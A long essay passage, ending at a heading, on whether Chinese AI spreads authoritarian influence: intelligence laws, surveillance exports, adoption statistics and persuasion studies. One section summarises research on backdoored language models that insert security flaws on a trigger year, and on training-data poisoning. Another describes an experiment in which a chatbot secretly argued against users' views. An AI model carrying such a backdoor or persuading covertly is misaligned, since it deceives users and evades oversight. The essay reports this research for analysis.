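China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with law", and to keep secret what they know of it. It also lets intelligence agencies request this help. Lawyers disagree about how much a company would have to hand over, because the law doesn't mention foreign users' data and requires agencies to respect individual rights. In practice, a Chinese company that considered a demand unlawful would have no independent court to hear its case. Because of the duty of secrecy, outsiders can't rely on a company's assurance that it has never received a request.

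The US government has broad powers over American providers too. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, police with a warrant can obtain data that an American company controls even if the server is abroad. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress passed in 2008 and has renewed several times, let intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies without a warrant for each person. A special court reviewed the general procedures.

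The main difference is that American companies can resist government demands. In 2016 Apple publicly fought a court order to help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's phone, and nobody at Apple went to prison. But American law protects Americans far better than it protects foreigners abroad. A Kenyan hospital that chooses ChatGPT over DeepSeek gets a provider that can challenge the US government in court, but the hospital still sends its questions to a foreign country whose intelligence agencies may lawfully seek them.

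Providers also examine their customers' activity for their own reasons. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group linked to the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to automate parts of a spying campaign against dozens of governments and companies (Tong and Cai 2025, *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road*). Anthropic could investigate the campaign because it could see what the users were doing. Most people would welcome the investigation, but it depended on the same access that worries DeepSeek's critics.

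### What a downloaded model could hide

A user who runs a Chinese model on their own server avoids all this. The weights can't send data by themselves, and although the program that runs them can, the user chooses that program and can cut its internet connection.

Some models come with extra code, which a programmer can read before running it. Some older file formats can also carry commands that run when the user opens the file, but newer formats that store only numbers remove that danger. A model acting as an agent, with the ability to browse the web or send email, could pass on private data if someone had trained it to.

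A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and other researchers, mostly at Anthropic, built one for the paper *Sleeper Agents*. Their model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training didn't remove the backdoor. The next year Anthropic and two British institutes found that 250 documents planted in the training data were enough to make models of up to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. An outsider might therefore be able to put a backdoor into an American or a Chinese model by publishing text that its developer later collects.

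Nobody has publicly shown that a Chinese developer planted a backdoor in a major open-weight model. The closest evidence is CrowdStrike's finding that DeepSeek's R1 wrote less secure code for Uyghurs and Tibetans, but CrowdStrike thought this was unlikely to be deliberate.

Proving that a model has no backdoor is much harder than finding one. Suppose the trigger is a sequence of five tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. There are 10²⁵ such sequences, and a tester who tried a million every second for a century would cover about one in three billion. Cleverer methods look for unusual patterns inside the model, but they can also miss backdoors. In 2022 the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions in cryptography, someone can build a backdoor that no practical amount of querying will reveal.

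A careful user can limit the damage without settling the question. A model with no internet connection can't send data out, and a programmer can check the code it writes before anyone runs it. These precautions also make sense for American models. Beijing also has a reason not to put a backdoor in a public file. It would stay there for anyone to find, and its discovery would ruin the reputation of Chinese open models. If Chinese intelligence wants the questions foreigners ask, it could get them more easily from a hosted service.

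### Who buys surveillance systems

China had exported surveillance systems for police and public safety to more than 80 countries by late 2019, according to Asia Policy Program's *Sheena Greitens Contributes to Wilson Center Report on The Rise of China* (2021). Most of these sales involved cameras, face recognition and software that combines police records, not chatbots.

In *Dealing with demand for China's global surveillance exports* (Brookings, 2020), the political scientist Sheena Chestnut Greitens examined why countries buy Chinese surveillance systems. She found that countries strategically important to China were more likely to adopt them, but so were countries with high crime rates. How democratic a country was made relatively little difference. The buyers were often city or regional officials trying to reduce violent crime, and Greitens thought it was too early to know whether the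 systems would damage democracy.

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) used more data in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*. They started with a Carnegie Endowment bibliography, added news and company announcements, and then searched for deals by 2,878 surveillance AI companies. Their software picked out possible sales, and people checked them. They found 1,636 deals from 2008 to 2021, of which China accounted for 250 and the United States for 215. They also compared buyers by political system for the 100 largest economies.

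**Average number of surveillance AI deals per importing country**

| Importing countries | From all exporters | From China | From the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 mature democracies | 18.2 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 52 autocracies and weak democracies | 8.5 | 2.2 | 0.8 |

The autocracies and weak democracies made about a quarter of their deals with China, while the mature democracies made less than a tenth of theirs with it. After allowing for wealth and distance, Beraja and colleagues estimated that a country in the less democratic group was 22 percentage points more likely to buy surveillance AI from China, relative to the pattern for China's other advanced exports. They found no such bias in American sales. These findings needn't contradict Greitens, because China's deals were split almost equally between the two groups. The bias stands out mainly because less democratic countries tend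 to be poorer and buy less advanced technology of all kinds.

These governments also had plenty of other suppliers. In the same figures, nearly three quarters of their deals were with non-Chinese companies.

When unrest rose sharply (by one standard deviation), autocracies and weak democracies were 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to buy surveillance AI from China in the same year. The estimate is only about twice its standard error, so the true effect could be quite small. But purchases didn't rise in the years before the unrest, and the pattern didn't appear in mature democracies or in purchases from the United States. These results suggest that some governments turned to Chinese suppliers because they already wanted to control protest.

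It is much less clear whether the purchases then made those governments more repressive. Elections became less free and fair in countries that bought more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest. The decline was about as large in countries that bought American AI during unrest, though that estimate was less certain. Beraja and colleagues think the imports and the worse elections may both have resulted from governments tightening control. They also report that one of 21 heavy importers later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of 23 light importers. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about one time in nine.

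The data has other limits. Companies don't announce every sale, and the researchers knew the price of only about 5 per cent of the deals. American firms may keep quiet about sales to dictators, but the main results hardly changed when the researchers left American exports out of the comparison.

Chinese police helped create this export industry. The same economists found in earlier work that companies with police contracts gained access to valuable data (such as street camera footage), developed more new products, and became more likely to export. So repression in China can make surveillance technology cheaper and better for foreign buyers, even if the Chinese government never asks anyone to buy it.

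Beijing does promote police cooperation more directly. It has signed at least 205 police and security agreements with more than 74 countries since 2006, according to the Strauss Center's *China's Authoritarian Exports* (2025). Chinese organisations have also built police training facilities in Nepal, Costa Rica, Samoa and Uzbekistan. Training may change how officers work more than a camera does, but not every partner is a dictatorship, since Costa Rica is a democracy.

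### Pakistan's firewall and the Geedge leak

In September 2025, activists published about 600 gigabytes of internal files from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company, and MESA, a related state laboratory. Fang Binxing, known as the father of China's Great Firewall, founded Geedge in 2018. The files show that Geedge supplied systems to Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Myanmar and Ethiopia.

Geedge's main product, the Tiangou Secure Gateway, is a device that telecom companies install at points where large amounts of internet traffic pass. It uses deep packet inspection, which examines the contents and pattern of traffic to identify the sites and apps people are using. An operator can then block a site or slow down a virtual private network (VPN), a tool people use to get around censorship. In *Technical Analysis of the Geedge Networks Firewall Source Code Leak*, Ablove, Walker and colleagues (2026) ran the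 gateway from the leaked code and found quirks in how it handles traffic that also appear in China's Great Firewall. Risky Business' *Academics find source code overlaps between Geedge and China's Great Firewall* describes the gateway as one of the firewall's three known filtering systems. Geedge's customers abroad are therefore buying technology closely related to what China uses at home.

Tong and Cai found that Geedge gives its clients software for setting their own blocking rules, so they don't have to copy China's list of forbidden subjects. In *Geedge Cases*, Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues (2026) tested from several countries whether the world's million most popular internet domains were reachable. China blocked 0.8 per cent of them, Myanmar 0.2 per cent and Pakistan 1.9 per cent. The comparison is rough because the tests inside and outside China differed, but Pakistan evidently has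 its own priorities. For example, it has long blocked pornography.

Chinese involvement continues after the sale. Geedge updates the underlying software from China and keeps a shared database of VPN servers, so a server that one client discovers can soon stop working in another country. According to Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025), its staff also manage clients' systems remotely, and people's data has reached students at the MESA laboratory. A Chinese student could therefore study data from the Pakistani government's surveillance of its own citizens. Tong and Cai found no explicit orders from the Chinese state in the files, though they doubt that the distinction between the company and the state matters much.

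Pakistan is the best test of whether Chinese supply creates the demand for surveillance. It installed its first national web monitoring system in 2018 with equipment from Sandvine, a Canadian company. Geedge, a Chinese company, replaced that system in 2023, after Sandvine pulled out. Amnesty International's *Pakistan* (2025) reports that even the new system depends on components from Niagara Networks in the United States and Thales in France. Pakistan's armed forces and intelligence service can also intercept calls and messages through a separate system, which uses technology from the German company Utimaco, supplied with help from an Emirati firm. Amnesty estimates that this system can monitor more than four million people at a time.

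Pakistan's government thus wanted a firewall before Geedge arrived and bought from whoever would sell. But Chinese supply still mattered, because it gave the government a replacement when the Canadian company left. In The New Arab's *Pakistan spying on millions through phone-tapping, firewall, Amnesty says*, the human rights professor Ben Wagner says that centres for monitoring calls are common around the world, while filtering the public's internet is rare. He expects such restrictions to spread as the tools become easier to use. A government without the engineers to build a firewall may well settle for a weaker one, or none, if nobody sells it a finished product.

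In Myanmar, which has been under military rule since a coup in 2021, Tong and Cai have found no direct evidence so far that officials have used Geedge's products to target activists. But the products give officials the capacity to do so, and people have good reason to fear it.

### American equipment in Chinese police stations

China bought much of its surveillance system from American companies. The Associated Press investigation *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025) found that American firms had sold billions of dollars' worth of technology to China's police, government and surveillance companies over 25 years. It drew on tens of thousands of leaked emails, confidential government and company papers, and more than 100 interviews. German, Japanese and Korean firms also sold to China, but on a much smaller scale.

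Some of this was ordinary equipment that any large organisation might buy, such as databases and hard drives, but some of it was not. Classified plans from 2009 describe IBM working with Huadi, a state-owned defence contractor, on the main police system for censoring the internet and tracking people officials considered a threat. In a pamphlet that cited that year's riots in Xinjiang, IBM also promised to help officials stop trouble before it happened. In 2019 Dell used its Chinese social media account to promote a laptop with "all-race recognition".

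IBM called any such dealings "old, stale interactions" and said it had barred sales to police in Xinjiang and Tibet since 2015. IBM and several other companies said they had obeyed export laws. They may well have, since American restrictions on police equipment for China date from 1989 and don't cover many newer products. Sales fell considerably from 2019, after the United States imposed sanctions over Xinjiang, and Chinese companies have since replaced some of the American technology.

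American computers made Chinese policing more effective, when they should have made it more accountable if technology brought its maker's political system with it. Kang's findings are strong evidence that the buyer's laws and aims decide how a government uses a surveillance tool. They are also a reason to hold sellers responsible, because several knew what the police wanted and advertised accordingly.

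### Language models as censors and spies

Chinese censors have traditionally relied on lists of forbidden words and many human reviewers. A word list catches the name of a banned book but misses a joke that alludes to it. A language model can process the whole post and infer what the writer means. It is also cheap. If a small model costs ten cents per million tokens, processing a billion posts of 100 tokens each would cost $10,000.

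A leaked collection of 133,000 items suggests that someone in China has been building such a system. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* describes it as material for instructing a model to sort posts into 38 categories, from sport to sensitive politics, and rank them. Nobody has established who made it, so it is better evidence of what is technically possible than of what the government uses. Wang cites a 2025 report by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, which found that China was using models in minority languages to increase its surveillance of ethnic minorities at home and abroad. Until recently, police needed people who knew Uyghur or Tibetan to read messages in those languages.

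American models can also be used for surveillance. OpenAI reported that people in China had used its products to monitor social media for comments critical of China, according to Global Voices. OpenAI could detect this only because they were using its hosted service.

Democracies want language models for intelligence work too. The Pentagon already used Claude, and early in 2026 it insisted that Anthropic let it use the model for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop two limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Defence officials said they did not intend to spy on Americans illegally and that a private company shouldn't decide what the military may do. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered that the law had not caught up with AI. His reason was that the government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant,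 and a model could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life.

In late February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might exploit. OpenAI made an agreement with the Pentagon and soon added a clause against deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures in March. In April, however, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related order while it considered the case.

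A Chinese company could hardly have refused its government in public, taken it to court and won even a temporary victory. Yet the dispute also showed how much Americans' privacy can depend on the wording of a contract and on a company's willingness to lose a customer. Anthropic supported using its models for lawful foreign intelligence, and OpenAI's added clause covered only Americans, so neither company had promised such protection to people in other countries.

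## How widely Chinese models are used outside China

The claim that authoritarian control will spread with Chinese AI depends on premise 4, that people outside China widely adopt Chinese systems. Developers download far more Chinese model files than American ones, but Chinese models have far fewer users and earn far less money.

Chinese models can lead in downloads in a country where American models have more users and revenue. Suppose 500 software companies in an imaginary country use a small Chinese open-weight model, and each company's testing system downloads it again 40 times a day. That makes 600,000 downloads in a 30-day month. The companies' products have 200,000 users, who pay the model's developer nothing. An American chatbot has three million users in the same country, 15 times as many, and 5 per cent of them pay $20 a month, which brings in $3 million a month. Nobody can download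 the chatbot's model, so it adds nothing to the download count.

### Downloads

Most download figures come from Hugging Face, an American website where developers share models. The site counts every request for a model's files as a download, according to *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a study of about 1,500 open language models. Automatic tests, bots and repeated requests therefore inflate the count, especially for small models. But a bank that downloads a model once and uses it to serve two million customers adds only one download. The count also excludes downloads from other platforms and all use of models through hosted services.

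In August 2026 several outlets reported that Alibaba's Qwen models had passed 3 billion downloads. The number came from an email that Alibaba sent to journalists, according to TNW's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model*, although Zhang (2026), in *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot*, attributed it to Hugging Face. Hugging Face had counted 2.045 billion downloads for the first seven months of the year, so Alibaba's number is almost 50% higher.

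*Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), from the Chinese trade promotion body CCPIT, attributes the difference to downloads from other platforms, such as Alibaba's own ModelScope. The figures may also cover different periods. CCPIT describes the 3 billion as a cumulative total, while Fortune reported that Qwen had reached it in six months.

Hugging Face's lower number is the better guide to use abroad, because China has blocked the site since 2023, though developers there can still reach copies of it, and ModelScope mainly serves Chinese developers. Hugging Face counted 418 million downloads for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's, so Qwen led Google by about five to one on the same site. Comparing Alibaba's 3 billion with Google's 418 million mixes two different counts and raises the lead to seven to one. China's industry ministry gives a figure of more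 than 10 billion downloads for all Chinese open models by July (Ma 2026, *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases*). That total is worldwide, so it presumably includes downloads inside China.

Small and old models dominate Hugging Face's download totals. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 summarises the platform's August report in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*. Among models of known size, those with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83 per cent of downloads, and those with more than 100 billion for 1 per cent. Developers downloaded one model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, 1.55 billion times in seven months, nearly four times the total for all of Google's models. It turns sentences into lists of numbers so that software can compare them.

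China's share of downloads depends heavily on which models a study includes.

| What the study counted | Period | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models on Hugging Face | August 2024 to August 2025 | 17.1% | 15.8% |
| Popular new models only | 2025 | 44.2% | 27.9% |
| About 1,500 language models | November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% | 35% |

The first row comes from Stanford figures reported by The Decoder, and the second from a study described in The Decoder's *China wins the open model race*. The third is calculated from Lambert and Brand's totals of 1.15 billion downloads for China and 723 million for the United States. Shares in the first row are low partly because it includes thousands of models from individuals and other countries. China leads in every row, but its share could accurately be reported as a sixth or as more than half, depending on the row used.

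Lambert and Brand also compared each model with others of similar size and age, so that the smallest models would not dominate the results. Among large models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super had 17 to 20 times the typical number of downloads, while DeepSeek V3.2 had far fewer than is typical. American companies can evidently still attract developers when they release a large open model.

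### Derivative models

A count of derivative models shows which original models developers like to build on. Hugging Face relies on uploaders to name the parent model, so the count misses derivatives whose uploaders don't name one, as well as those that companies keep private. It also includes experiments that nobody uses, and 85.6 per cent of the models on the site have had fewer than 200 downloads. The count therefore overstates the number of finished products, but it may leave out many of the commercially important ones.

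Published totals for Qwen range from 2,800 to 300,000, and differences in date and method explain much of that range. *Two Loops* (Luong, March 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, put the total on Hugging Face at over 100,000. Hugging Face's August report gave 151,448, with 180 to 210 more appearing each day, according to Constellation Research. By the end of November the total had passed 170,000, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026). These three figures are consistent, because 200 a day adds about 20,000 in a hundred days.

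Alibaba's figure of more than 300,000 Qwen derivatives is also self-reported, and it is about twice what Hugging Face recorded at the time. The total of 2,800, at the low end, must be old or cover something much narrower than the whole family, such as a single model, because Qwen gains that many derivatives on Hugging Face in about two weeks.

The kind of derivative matters too. Hugging Face has published a breakdown from an earlier date, when Qwen had 134,553.

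| Parent models | All derivatives | Adapters | Fine-tuned models | Compressed copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 134,553 | 94,320 | 28,908 | 9,564 |
| Google | 74,703 | 38,865 | 32,433 | 3,187 |
| Meta (main account) | 38,818 | 13,225 | 21,056 | 3,597 |

An adapter is a small file of adjustments that a developer loads on top of a model's original weights. It takes little computing power to make, and some people make dozens while testing an idea. Adapters account for 70 per cent of Qwen's total. Google had more fully fine-tuned models than Qwen, though Google's count includes older models that are not chatbots.

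Lambert and Brand removed derivatives with five or fewer downloads and copies that only change the file format. They still found that 70 per cent of new derivatives in February 2026 came from Chinese originals, up from 10 per cent in November 2023. So the shift towards Chinese models is real, even if Alibaba's headline number exaggerates its scale.

Most of the American open models with more than 100 billion parameters released in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones, according to 华尔街见闻. Many came from Nvidia and AMD, which adapt popular models to run well on their own chips and may be more interested in selling hardware than in using the models.

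### One country, three answers

Choi Seong-jin, a business professor at Hanyang University, studied the use of Chinese AI in South Korea for the think tank Rockbridge Network Korea. Of 1,845 derivative models that Korean accounts put on Hugging Face from January to August 2026, 49.3 per cent started from a Chinese model, 35.9 per cent from an American one and 14.9 per cent from a Korean one. Qwen was the starting point for 864 of them. Moon (2026) reports in *Chinese AI powers half of Korea's new models* that the Chinese share was 1.2 per cent in 2023 and 22 per cent in 2025.

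The Korea Times headline on Lee's article (2026), *Nearly half of new Korean AI services based on Chinese foundation models*, overstates the finding, because the study counted files on Hugging Face, not services. Moon makes clear that it counted only derivatives. It would not include a Korean product that sends its questions to ChatGPT.

Choi also surveyed 102 companies, none of which said it used Chinese AI services. Of 57 individual developers whose published code he examined, 14 (about a quarter) had projects involving Chinese models. Both findings appear in the Global Times article by 李 and 唐 (2026), *韩智库报告：今年1至8月，韩国近半新AI模型基于中国基模*.

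Company surveys probably understate the use of Chinese models, because managers report only what they know and are willing to admit. They may not know that a programmer has tried Qwen or that a supplier's software contains a Chinese model. They also have a reason not to disclose use, since 80.2 per cent of the surveyed firms cited possible data leaks as a concern about Chinese models. The survey covered only 102 firms, all small or medium-sized, so its results can't represent a whole economy.

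The robotics researcher Liu Shaoshan told 李 and 唐 that the results do not conflict, because Hugging Face reflects developers' technical choices, while the survey reflects what firms formally buy and install. That is the most sensible interpretation. Chinese models have become a normal starting point for Korean developers, but that doesn't mean half of Korean businesses depend on them.

### Tokens on OpenRouter

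OpenRouter, an American company, gives software developers one account for sending requests to hundreds of models, and it publishes how many tokens each model handles. Token counts are a better sign of actual use than downloads, because someone has to send the text. But OpenRouter mostly attracts developers who switch between models to save money. Its figures leave out people who use ChatGPT's app, companies that buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and anyone who runs downloaded weights on their own computers. They also don't show how many people use a model, since one programming agent can get through millions of tokens in an afternoon.

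Chinese models handled at least about half of the tokens on OpenRouter from 3 to 9 August 2026. They processed 34.25 trillion tokens and American models 9.17 trillion, according to Global Times' *Chinese AI models sweep top spots in major rankings* (2026), while Zhang gives a total of 69 trillion for the same week. About 25.6 trillion tokens are therefore in neither national count, probably because those counts cover only the ten most popular models, six of which were Chinese. Chinese models had 79 per cent of the two national counts combined, but the American share of all traffic can't be calculated from these figures.

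Other estimates measure the Chinese share of different totals. Lambert and Brand put it at 72.7 per cent in January, but only among leading open models, which exclude Claude and most of OpenAI's models. CodeSOTA's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) gives 52 per cent for April among the nine largest suppliers. The shares can also change quickly. American models' tokens more than doubled in that August week, and Sinolytics, a consultancy, attributes an earlier jump of about 150 per cent in weekly traffic to free offers of one Chinese and one American model.

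OpenRouter's data cover only customers who chose to use the service, not a sample selected to represent all AI users. *The AI ‘death zone’ is here* (Minevich, 2026), published in *Fortune*, called OpenRouter the nearest thing the industry has to a Nielsen rating, the standard measure of American television audiences. That comparison is misleading because Nielsen selects households to represent the whole country.

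OpenRouter is also small. It handles about 250 trillion tokens a month, according to Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*. Google said in October 2025 that its products were processing 1.3 quadrillion a month, more than five times as many, although that included AI summaries in its search engine. Sacra estimates OpenRouter's revenue at $140 million a year and its fee at about 5 per cent, so customers spend roughly $2.8 billion a year through it on all models together. OpenAI's annualised revenue had already passed $20 billion by the end of 2025.

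Even on OpenRouter, most of the money may go to American companies. Sinolytics lists DeepSeek V4 Flash at $0.28 per million output tokens and Claude Opus 4.8 at $25. In the August figures, Chinese models handled 3.7 times as many tokens as American ones. If the average American token cost ten times as much as a Chinese one, the low end of CodeSOTA's range for premium suppliers, American companies earned 2.7 times as much as Chinese ones that week.

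The Global Times also repeats a claim from the People's Daily that Chinese models consistently account for more than 30 per cent of the tokens American companies use. The claim is based on data from an unnamed platform, probably OpenRouter. If so, the figure covers only the tokens those companies buy there, which may be a small part of their total use.

Chinese models appear to be less widely used on a second platform, Vercel, an American service for running websites and apps. Open models handled nearly a third of its AI requests in June 2026, according to 龙 in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*. That share includes American open models, so the Chinese share must have been lower.

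### App users, revenue and countries

Counts of app users come closest to measuring how many ordinary people a developer reaches. They exclude people who use a model inside another company's product, and they count someone with three accounts three times. They also favour hosted services, where American companies are strongest.

OpenAI said in February 2026 that ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users, and its chief executive said India had 100 million. Google reported more than 750 million monthly users for its Gemini app at about the same time. Alibaba's Qwen app had passed 100 million monthly users in January, but most of them were in China, where OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT.

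The gap in revenue is wider. MiniMax depends on foreign customers more than most Chinese AI companies do, with over 70 per cent of its sales outside mainland China. In its stock market filing, it reported revenue of about $53 million for the first nine months of 2025, or roughly $70 million a year. OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of that year was nearly 300 times as much. Revenue understates the reach of free models, though, because a company that downloads Qwen pays Alibaba nothing.

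Microsoft published the most detailed estimates by country in January 2026. It used anonymous data from its own software and adjusted for how many people in each country have computers and internet access. It estimated that about one person in six worldwide used a generative AI tool in the second half of 2025. DeepSeek's share of use was 89 per cent in China, 56 per cent in Belarus, 49 per cent in Cuba, 43 per cent in Russia, about a quarter in Iran and slightly less in Syria. Its share was between 11 and 14 per cent in several African countries, including Ethiopia and Uganda.

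OpenAI doesn't offer its services in Russia, Belarus, Cuba, Iran or Syria, so DeepSeek's high shares there owe a lot to the absence of its main competitor. The African figures are more informative, because people there can choose. Microsoft thought that DeepSeek's free app and its partnerships with firms such as Huawei had helped it there. These are shares of AI users, not of the population. If 8 per cent of a country's people use AI and DeepSeek has 13 per cent of that use, it reaches about one person in a hundred.

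These estimates leave out other Chinese apps and every downloaded copy of DeepSeek's models, so they understate China's reach. Microsoft also sells AI services and owns a large stake in OpenAI, so it has an interest in how governments see Chinese competition. Even so, its numbers are hard to reconcile with the idea that Chinese chatbots already dominate the developing world.

Foreign customers can lose access to American hosted services, a weakness that user counts don't show. Kan, Wang and Patel (2026) write in *Korea’s Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* that businesses and governments everywhere increasingly rely on American frontier models, but that their access depends on Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government. In the summer of 2026 the US government briefly banned overseas access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. A foreign company that had built its product on Fable 5 had to find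 another model.

### Why developers choose Chinese models

Developers most often cite price as their reason for using Chinese models. Choi found that these models cost about one thirty-fourth as much per output token as comparable leading models, but about a quarter as much on a complete set of test tasks. They probably generated many more tokens to do the same work, so a company that looks only at list prices will overestimate its savings. The savings are still large for a product with many users. An official at a Korean AI startup told Moon that the company mainly used Qwen and DeepSeek for its high-traffic services.

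Low prices matter more because the models also perform well. Hugging Face estimates in its November report, according to 凤凰网's summary, that the leading open models match the scores of the best closed ones two to five months later. In one test of web page design, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which costs $4.40 per million output tokens, beat Claude Fable 5, which costs $50.

Developers also want permission to change the models they download. Of 178 Chinese models with more than 20 billion parameters that appeared in the first seven months of 2026, 81 per cent had one of two standard licences that allow almost any use, including commercial use. Among American models of that size, 29 per cent did, according to 华尔街见闻. Another 41 per cent of the American models had terms written by their makers, which a cautious company would want a lawyer to read, and the rest had no clear licence.

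Some Chinese licences restrict where people may use the models. 김 (2026), in *중국 AI에 내준 안방…한국 이용 제한 현실로*, checked the terms of open-weight models from Baidu, Tencent and MiniMax and found that some exclude South Korea. A Korean developer can therefore download one of these models but have no right to build a product with it.

Qwen in particular benefits from its range of languages and sizes. It supports 119 languages and dialects, and its models range from small enough for a laptop to very large, so a team can test an idea cheaply and later move to a bigger model from the same family. Hospitals, banks and governments also like being able to host a model locally, which keeps their data in-house and protects them from a sudden ban like the one on Fable 5.

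### Cursor, Airbnb and Singapore

In March 2026, Cursor, an American company that makes a popular AI programming tool, released a model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it was built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Within a day or so, a user found a label in the software's traffic that pointed to Kimi, and Cursor confirmed the connection. Aman Sanger, one of Cursor's founders, said Kimi had performed best among the base models the company compared, and that leaving it out of the announcement had been a mistake. Another executive said that only about a quarter of the computing behind the finished model had gone into Kimi, and the rest into Cursor's own training.

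The usual measures don't capture this case well. Programmers who used Composer 2 counted as Cursor's customers, and most had no way of knowing that a Chinese model was involved. Cursor reached Kimi through Fireworks, an American hosting company, so customers didn't have to send their code to China. If other companies do the same without being caught, Chinese models have more users abroad than any app count shows.

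Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company's customer service agent relied heavily on Qwen because it was good, fast and cheap. Airbnb used 13 models in all, including some from OpenAI and Google, so describing it as a user of either Chinese or American AI would be accurate but incomplete.

Public projects are harder to count than company products because most of the evidence is announcements. Governments and suppliers often publicise launches but seldom say how many people use the result a year later. A list of national deployments therefore tends to exaggerate use, though it also misses officials who install a free model without announcing it. Governments may also reject Chinese components. In 2026, South Korea eliminated Naver Cloud from its programme for home-grown AI because the company's entry used parts of Qwen, as Moon reports.

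Singapore's is the best-documented national project to build on a Chinese model after using American ones. AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, built earlier versions of its SEA-LION models on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, then released a version built on Qwen3 in November 2025. The programme wanted a model that could handle languages such as Indonesian, Thai and Malay, which American models had often handled badly. Qwen3 was a good starting point because it covered many languages, and the developers trained it further on more than 100 billion tokens of Southeast Asian text. They also made a version that runs on an ordinary laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory, so a small business can use it without paying for a hosted service.

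AI Singapore can switch again if a better open model appears, so this choice did not commit it to China. It had released a Gemma version of the same generation a few months earlier. Switching would require some retraining and testing, but far less work than building a model from nothing.

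## Whether adoption gives Beijing influence, and how governments respond

Widespread use of Chinese AI gives Beijing influence over a country only if the models change what people there believe, if China can withdraw or alter something the country relies on, or if the country's government starts to follow Chinese rules. The evidence is best on beliefs, because researchers can run experiments to test whether the models change them.

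### Whether a slanted chatbot changes minds

The most realistic experiment so far used a chatbot built to resemble ChatGPT. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, recruited registered voters in three American states and let them use the chatbot for four weeks. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used the ordinary chatbot, and one of them afterwards had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

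The open conversation moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved it by 1 point, too little to distinguish from zero, although a more sensitive three-question scale showed a slight effect.

The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage one. The mentions were also short, typically 54 words in a conversation, against 212 in the open debate. People still rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the ordinary version and were less willing to keep using it. The chatbot ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, which both changed many minds in a separate test where they argued openly, so weak models don't explain the result.

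This is fairly reassuring about Chinese models. Velez and colleagues chose a subject related to jobs and money, which people often discuss with chatbots, and Taiwan or Xinjiang presumably comes up less. But they tested only hidden instructions, and a developer can instead train a slant into a model's weights. Their chatbot also inserted arguments into conversations about other subjects, whereas a censored Chinese model mostly shows its slant when someone asks about a restricted subject.

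An experiment on history summaries comes closer to that situation. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 Americans read about a 1919 strike in Seattle and student protests in 1968. Some read Wikipedia's account and others read one by GPT-4o. All the AI summaries were factually accurate, but some were deliberately given a liberal or conservative slant. The researchers then scored readers' opinions on related issues from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

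| Summary | Average opinion afterwards |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, conservative slant | 3.36 |
| Wikipedia | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o, no instructed slant | 3.57 |
| GPT-4o, liberal slant | 3.67 |

So an accurate account can shift opinion through emphasis alone, even when nobody asks the model for a slant. The shifts are small, and Shu and colleagues measured them immediately after people read the text, so they may not last.

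Knowing that a chatbot is Chinese may not protect its users from being persuaded by it. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, had 403 Americans debate GPT-4o, telling some that the chatbot was American and others that it was Chinese. Those who thought it was Chinese had less trust in its intentions beforehand, but it changed their minds just as much. However, the topics were government surveillance and whether social media makes people stupid, and people might be warier of a Chinese chatbot that defended Beijing's claim to Taiwan.

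Open propaganda can even backfire. Incerti, Elkobi and Mattingly (2026), in *Foreign influencer operations*, built a copy of TikTok and had more than 8,500 Americans watch videos on it for four minutes. Videos from Chinese state media made viewers less favourable to China, while videos by pro-China influencers made them more favourable. If chatbots work the same way, a model that repeats official slogans will help Beijing less than one that sounds friendly.

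### What users never see

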